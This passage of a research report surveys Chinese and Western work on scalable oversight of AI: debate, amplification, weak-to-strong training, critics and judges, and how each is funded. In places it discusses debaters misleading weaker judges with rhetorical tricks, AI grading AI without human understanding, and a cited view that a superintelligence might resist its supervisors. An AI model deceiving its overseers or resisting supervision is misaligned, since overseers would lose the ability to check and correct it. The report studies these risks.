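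People have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side padded its arguments, used jargon or fallacies, or repeated early claims to anchor the reader. These tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side had named the guilty suspect. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They ran the study at Brown University on a fairly modest budget, paying each participant about five dollars.

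#### Who pays for this work

Debate research outside China has a few sources of steady support. Google DeepMind pays for its own. Three of the researchers on its 2026 training study, Zachary Kenton, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Noah Siegel, also worked on the 2024 study of weak judges, and Brown-Cohen has led theoretical work on debate protocols since 2023. Elasky and colleagues, two of whom work at a small organisation called Palaestra Research, thank the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for support and the AI company Thinking Machines for free computing credits.

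Nothing similar is visible for judged debate in China. The two Chinese tests came from a university department and a company's language-model lab. Each group published one paper, and neither built on the other's work.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Amplification strengthens a supervisor by delegating parts of the work to assistants. For the million-line program, one assistant might check how it stores passwords and another might check who can read the files. In recursive reward modelling, each assistant helps people judge the next.

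Neither method appears among the Chinese papers that Concordia AI and the compilers of the *Shallow Review* singled out, though such short lists may have missed some work. The nearest analogues are these:

- **Background knowledge for a weak supervisor.** The Beijing Jiaotong assistant that wrote notes on science questions did one step of what amplification requires, which is to hand part of the work to a stronger model. But the supervisor never split a question up, and its improved judgements never trained a better assistant.
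- **A supervisor that improves with each generation.** The automatic evaluator that Sang and colleagues proposed for a later phase would be the strongest aligned model so far, which would supervise the next one. This is close to recursive reward modelling, except that it removes the person. Sang and colleagues haven't tested it.
- **DeepSeek's automated labelling.** The pipeline that replaced human labelling of proofs for DeepSeekMath-V2 is the nearest Chinese work to a recursive scheme in actual use, but it had no weaker supervisor.

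Lang and colleagues also suggest that researchers could combine weak-to-strong training with task decomposition, the core of amplification. They credit the idea to Jan Leike and leave it for future work.

The second item's obvious weakness is that each generation could pass its mistakes to the next with no person to notice. Sang and colleagues argue that keeping the gap to a single generation makes supervision easier, and their data give this some support. When they improved a small GPT-2 supervisor by combining many copies of it, a medium-sized student gained about two points and the largest student gained nothing. But making the student easier to teach does not keep errors from accumulating over many generations.

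Western work on amplification doesn't look very active either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, names amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate as the proposed approaches to scalable oversight, but studies only debate. It cites the original 2018 papers for the first two, as do Kenton and colleagues, while its citations for debate run up to 2026. The MIT-led study of how oversight scales with the capability gap tested four games, including debate but not amplification.

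This is only suggestive, because researchers who write about debate will know its recent literature best. Their references would miss work on amplification done under another name, such as task decomposition. Still, if there were an active Western programme on amplification, papers that introduce the field would probably mention something from it that is less than eight years old.

Western laboratories increasingly delegate review to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read another's output. As in amplification, people hand over work they can't do themselves. But in amplification the person breaks up the question and checks how the pieces fit together, whereas a researcher who forwards one model's output to another may not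 understand either the output or the review.

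## Why were some parts of the agenda taken up and others left?

Chinese groups have taken up weak-to-strong training, critics and AI judges far more readily than judged debate or amplification. Amplification seems to get little experimental attention anywhere, so its absence from Chinese work needs no explanation. The limited Chinese work on debate is more interesting, because several groups abroad keep testing it, while the two mainland teams that tried it have published one paper each.

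Researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose one method over another. Some of the most direct testimony comes from Nathan Labenz's trip to China for Cognitive Revolution, but Labenz named none of the researchers and asked mostly about other things. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) drew on dozens of interviews, but it was about the creation of a national safety body. Explanations of why groups took up some parts of the agenda and left others therefore rest mostly on inference from what they published.

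The best-supported explanation is that critics and judges were taken up because they also help developers build more capable models. The next best-supported is the practical demands of the experiments, followed by the shortage of long-term funding. Differences in outlook explain less than they first appear to, and unfamiliarity with the agenda explains almost nothing.

### Did Chinese researchers know about the neglected methods?

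Chinese researchers know about debate and amplification, since Chinese overviews of the field include both. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, by Huang Minlie and colleagues at Tsinghua University, sorts proposals for scalable oversight into three types. The first is decomposition, which covers amplification and recursive reward modelling. In the second, a powerful model writes feedback according to principles that people have set. The third is debate between AI agents, with a person setting the rules and making the final choice.

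*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, covers the same methods. It adds cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is uncertain about what people want and has to learn it by interacting with them. The 2023 alignment surveys led by researchers at Peking University and Tianjin University also cover debate and amplification.

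Chinese researchers follow current Western work closely too. Labenz met the leaders of a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read American safety discussions and report on them daily. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, speakers said that Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, had inspired their own studies.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible, because Chinese overviews sometimes obscure the purpose of debate. Huang Minlie of Tsinghua and colleagues call it a way for several AI agents to find the best answer, in which people play "a minimal role". This description plays down the weaker judge, so someone who learned about debate from it could reasonably think multi-agent debate was the same method. But this confusion can't have held back the teams at Beijing Jiaotong University and Alibaba,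 who built their experiments around a weaker supervisor.

Chinese researchers also know about decomposition, the main idea behind amplification. Huang Minlie and colleagues illustrate it with a study that found competition-level programming more efficient when a complex program is split into sub-functions.

### Critics and judges make models more capable

A developer has good reason to build a critic even if it has no interest in oversight. Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 problems and can tell whether a solution is correct 80% of the time. If it keeps only the solutions it judges correct, it keeps 24 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. About 63% of the remaining solutions are correct, so training on them should improve the model. If it judged at random, it would keep about 15 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, and the share of correct solutions would still be 30%.

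The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Huang Minlie and colleagues call the paper that formalised this idea the deepest theoretical analysis of self-improvement so far. By this reasoning, a better critic directly helps anyone who wants a better model.

Chinese groups may have chosen methods for their usefulness. If so, they would favour methods that raise benchmark scores and often wouldn't present the work as safety research. The record fits this explanation well. Fudan University's critic models and DeepSeek's proof verifier were both used to make a model better at maths, and the Shenzhen and Qwen team dropped "scalable oversight" from its paper's title.

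The best evidence comes from comparing multi-agent debate with judged debate. Multi-agent debate makes a system's own answers more accurate, and Chinese groups were publishing on it by 2023. Judged debate helps a weaker supervisor, so it is of little use to a developer who already has the correct answers. In Google DeepMind's debate-training experiment, the model trained on correct answers still outperformed the one trained through debate. When the judges are AI models, both kinds of debate need much the same equipment, so cost doesn't explain why multi-agent debate became much better known in China.

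Some Chinese researchers treat oversight and capability as a single problem. Huang Minlie and colleagues ask how developers can keep improving a model that is already smarter than people, and also how they can keep it safe and under control. Their answer to both is a loop of three models:

1. An attacker writes questions that the learner is likely to get wrong.
2. The learner answers them.
3. A critic explains in words what is good or bad about each answer.
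4. The learner trains on these explanations, with human experts stepping in on a small share of cases.

All three can be versions of the same model. The Tsinghua group describes the loop as essentially self-improvement and expects it to work first in mathematics and programming. The group cites early attempts at parts of the loop, such as AutoDetect, a set of AI agents that looks for another model's weaknesses. AutoDetect succeeded more than 30% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers can use the weaknesses it finds as training data.

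A loop like this could raise scores for a long time without solving the oversight problem, because a critic and learner that share a base model probably also share blind spots. Huang Minlie and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to produce less varied answers. One study found that adding fresh data slowed this decline without stopping it. Huang and colleagues leave open when human experts should intervene.

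Usefulness can't fully explain the pattern, though, because it applies in every country. Google gains as much from better critics as DeepSeek does, and DeepMind still funds debate research. The pressure to do useful work may be stronger on Chinese companies that are trying to catch up. Labenz had the impression that the younger Chinese start-ups were mostly racing to stay relevant, while established technology companies paid more attention to safety. Alibaba, the only Chinese company with a published test of judged debate, is in the established group. But that is a single example, and DeepSeek, a younger start-up, has done more than most companies on AI verifiers.

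Commercial value doesn't explain the interest in weak-to-strong training either. A developer with correct labels will usually get a better model by training on them, and one with a stronger model can use that as the supervisor instead. Yet Chinese groups have published more on weak-to-strong training than on any other method they openly present as safety research.

### What a small laboratory can run

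Weak-to-strong training is popular partly because it is easy to study. Researchers can use open models and public datasets, they need no human participants, and they can compare their results with earlier ones using the performance gap recovered. A group can produce a paper by changing the training loss and rerunning the standard comparisons.

The problem is also familiar to machine-learning researchers. Huang Minlie and colleagues define superalignment as designing algorithms that learn from "noisy-labeled data" when tasks are too complex for experts to label and the model is stronger than the experts. They point out that researchers have studied noisy data extensively, although it is harder to handle in language models, where a label can be wrong about a single word or a whole response. A student with ordinary machine-learning training can start working on learning from noisy labels right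 away.

Debate doesn't fit the definition nearly as well, because a debater may argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, whereas label noise isn't deliberate. Researchers who treat oversight as a noisy-label problem tend to look for a better training method, and have less reason to ask what happens when the strong model tries to mislead its judge. Huang Minlie and colleagues do take deliberate deception seriously, but they list it among the emerging risks for future work.

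Money alone can't have ruled out debate, although the usual practical objection is that it needs paid human judges. Judges in the Brown University study of rhetorical tricks received roughly $1,850 in total, less than half of what the JudgeLM team spent on GPT-4's verdicts. But the payments don't reflect all the work involved, since recruiting people takes time and a debate study needs questions that they can't easily answer by themselves.

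Xiaohongshu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are a partial counterexample, since they recruited experienced annotators for their study of critiques. A social media company can presumably find such people more easily than a university department can. DeepSeek also paid experts to mark proofs. Some Chinese groups can clearly run studies with people, and their choice to study critiques suggests that cost wasn't the only reason for leaving debate alone.

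Limited computing power may have mattered more than the price of human judges. A debate with an AI judge is cheap to run, but the smallest judge models gained nothing from debate in either the Beijing Jiaotong experiment or Elasky and colleagues' tests. A university lab that could run only small models in 2024 was therefore likely to get a disappointing result, which would give other groups little reason to continue.

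The larger Qwen models that benefited from debate in Elasky and colleagues' tests are Chinese, so model size is now much less of an obstacle for anyone with a moderate computing budget. If small models were the main problem, more Chinese debate papers should appear over the next year or two. If they don't, the more likely reason is a lack of interest or of long-term support.

### Who would pay for a long project?

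Labenz thinks the biggest structural difference between Chinese and American AI safety is that China lacks a comparable nonprofit sector. In the United States, a few people can work on an unpopular idea for years if they convince one wealthy donor. Labenz found that Chinese nonprofits need more government approval and mostly provide conventional social services, funded by conventional donors. Universities do most of the safety research instead. The researchers Labenz met had risen through ordinary academic careers, and their work was less speculative and more concerned with reliability. One professor told Labenz that colleagues did not compare their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe over lunch.

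According to EconoTimes, an essay by Nick Corvino, published in ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", but the evidence for this is limited. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research, but the figures don't show how much of this reached AI safety. Ten days after the essay, Concordia AI listed AI safety funding among the topics of its newsletter, so the question was evidently getting some attention.

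Foreign money doesn't easily fill the gap. China's Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in the country or file temporary activities through a Chinese partner, and money for those activities has to pass through the partner's bank account. Coefficient Giving, which supported Elasky and colleagues' work on debate, would presumably have found it much harder to support a similar small team in Beijing.

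Government-run research might have been another source of support. The British and American AI safety institutes test models and do some research. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and saw few signs that it would test models or do research at home. They write that the government's immediate priority was innovation and economic growth.

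If institutions are the reason, Chinese researchers should do well on topics that yield a paper every few months and badly on topics that take years to produce results. Debate seems to be one of the slow topics, since DeepMind had worked on it for several years before its debate-training study, which still produced only a small gain in accuracy. The two isolated Chinese papers on debate fit this prediction.

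Academic careers don't prevent sustained work, however. Wei Yao and Yong Liu have published a series of papers on weak-to-strong training at Renmin University. Each paper had a theorem or an experiment that could stand by itself, which suggests that universities can support a long programme if it divides into publishable steps. Judged-debate studies don't always come from nonprofits or companies either, as Brown University produced one. Institutions are probably a better explanation for why Chinese work on debate didn't last than for why so few groups tried it.

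The institutions are also changing. Zeng and colleagues list an official laboratory, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, among their affiliations. At the launch of the Tsinghua hub, speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which give safety researchers a shared place to work. They plan to send students abroad and bring international residents to Beijing. Concordia's newsletter also mentions a new safety department at ByteDance. These bodies could give researchers the time that debate needs, though researchers might equally spend it on evaluations or the security of AI agents.

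### Do Chinese researchers see the problem differently?

Perhaps Chinese researchers left some methods alone because they disagree with the thinking behind them. The best-known Chinese alternative is the "45-degree line" proposed by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou argues that capability and safety should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Labenz takes this to imply that there is little point in perfecting safety measures for capabilities that don't exist yet, which would mean that methods for overseeing superhuman models can wait.

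But the 45-degree rule doesn't exclude them. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the paper in which Zhou and colleagues proposed the rule also sets out a "Causal Ladder" of safety techniques. The lowest level trains a model to behave roughly as intended, the middle one lets people intervene in how it works, and the highest has the model reflect on its own actions and values. Scalable oversight is on the ladder, although Logogram objects that it is a research goal and not a technique anyone can apply yet. The rule also becomes more demanding as models improve, because once a model outperforms the experts who check it, keeping its safety level with its capability requires finding a way to supervise it.

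Zeng and colleagues have a more basic disagreement with the agenda. They write that scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization have "fundamental flaws" because both impose human values on AI in one direction. They argue that a real superintelligence might resist its supervisors or have no reason to keep behaving as a "learner". They want people and AI to shape shared values together. Their plan includes outside oversight, in which people make the final decisions with help from automated checks they can interpret. It also calls for AI with self-awareness and empathy, which would lead it to choose to protect people.

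This plan relies on empathy, which requires understanding other minds, but the same understanding helps an AI deceive them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, so they keep the outside oversight. Their plan therefore still has to solve the original problem of how people can check a system that knows more than they do. Their objection also doesn't explain why Chinese groups took up weak-to-strong training enthusiastically but not debate, since it applies equally to both. Yang Yaodong of Peking University co-authored the paper, and his group also works on weak-to-strong correction, so sharing Zeng's doubts evidently doesn't stop a researcher from working on the methods.

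Zeng's view may not be typical either. Labenz came away thinking the Chinese safety community firmly prefers AI that reliably follows clear rules to AI with a good character of its own. That preference should make researchers more interested in oversight, because someone has to check whether the AI is following the rules.

Chinese policymakers have given the risk of losing control of AI fairly low priority, which could weaken demand for the harder kinds of oversight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk but ranks it medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely to arise soon. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. In July 2026, however, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai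 that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster as AI advances.

Researchers' public statements don't reliably reflect the work they do. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and has said that investment in dealing with AI's risks should match enthusiasm for developing it. But Logogram notes that his academy hasn't been a major producer of safety research. It also suggests that some Chinese experts may comment or publish on safety largely to be seen as far-sighted.

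The same caution applies to the best evidence that leading Chinese researchers accept the oversight agenda, the updated Singapore Consensus on global priorities for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., July 2026). Its steering committee includes Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China. Researchers from Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and Fudan University also contributed.

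The document warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. It lists methods for verifying such oversight among the critical priorities. Chinese groups face this problem whenever they use one model to grade another's work, as in DeepSeek's automated labelling of proofs.

Joining a steering committee takes far less work than running a research programme, and a list drawn up by more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries has to leave room for nearly everyone's interests. Still, it's hard to argue that China's senior researchers reject the problem when four of them helped to lead an exercise that described it as critical. Zhou's laboratory has also worked on the problem, helping to train the proof verifier that outscored GPT-5.5, although Logogram found much of the lab's "SafeWork" research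 less relevant to the major risks of advanced AI.
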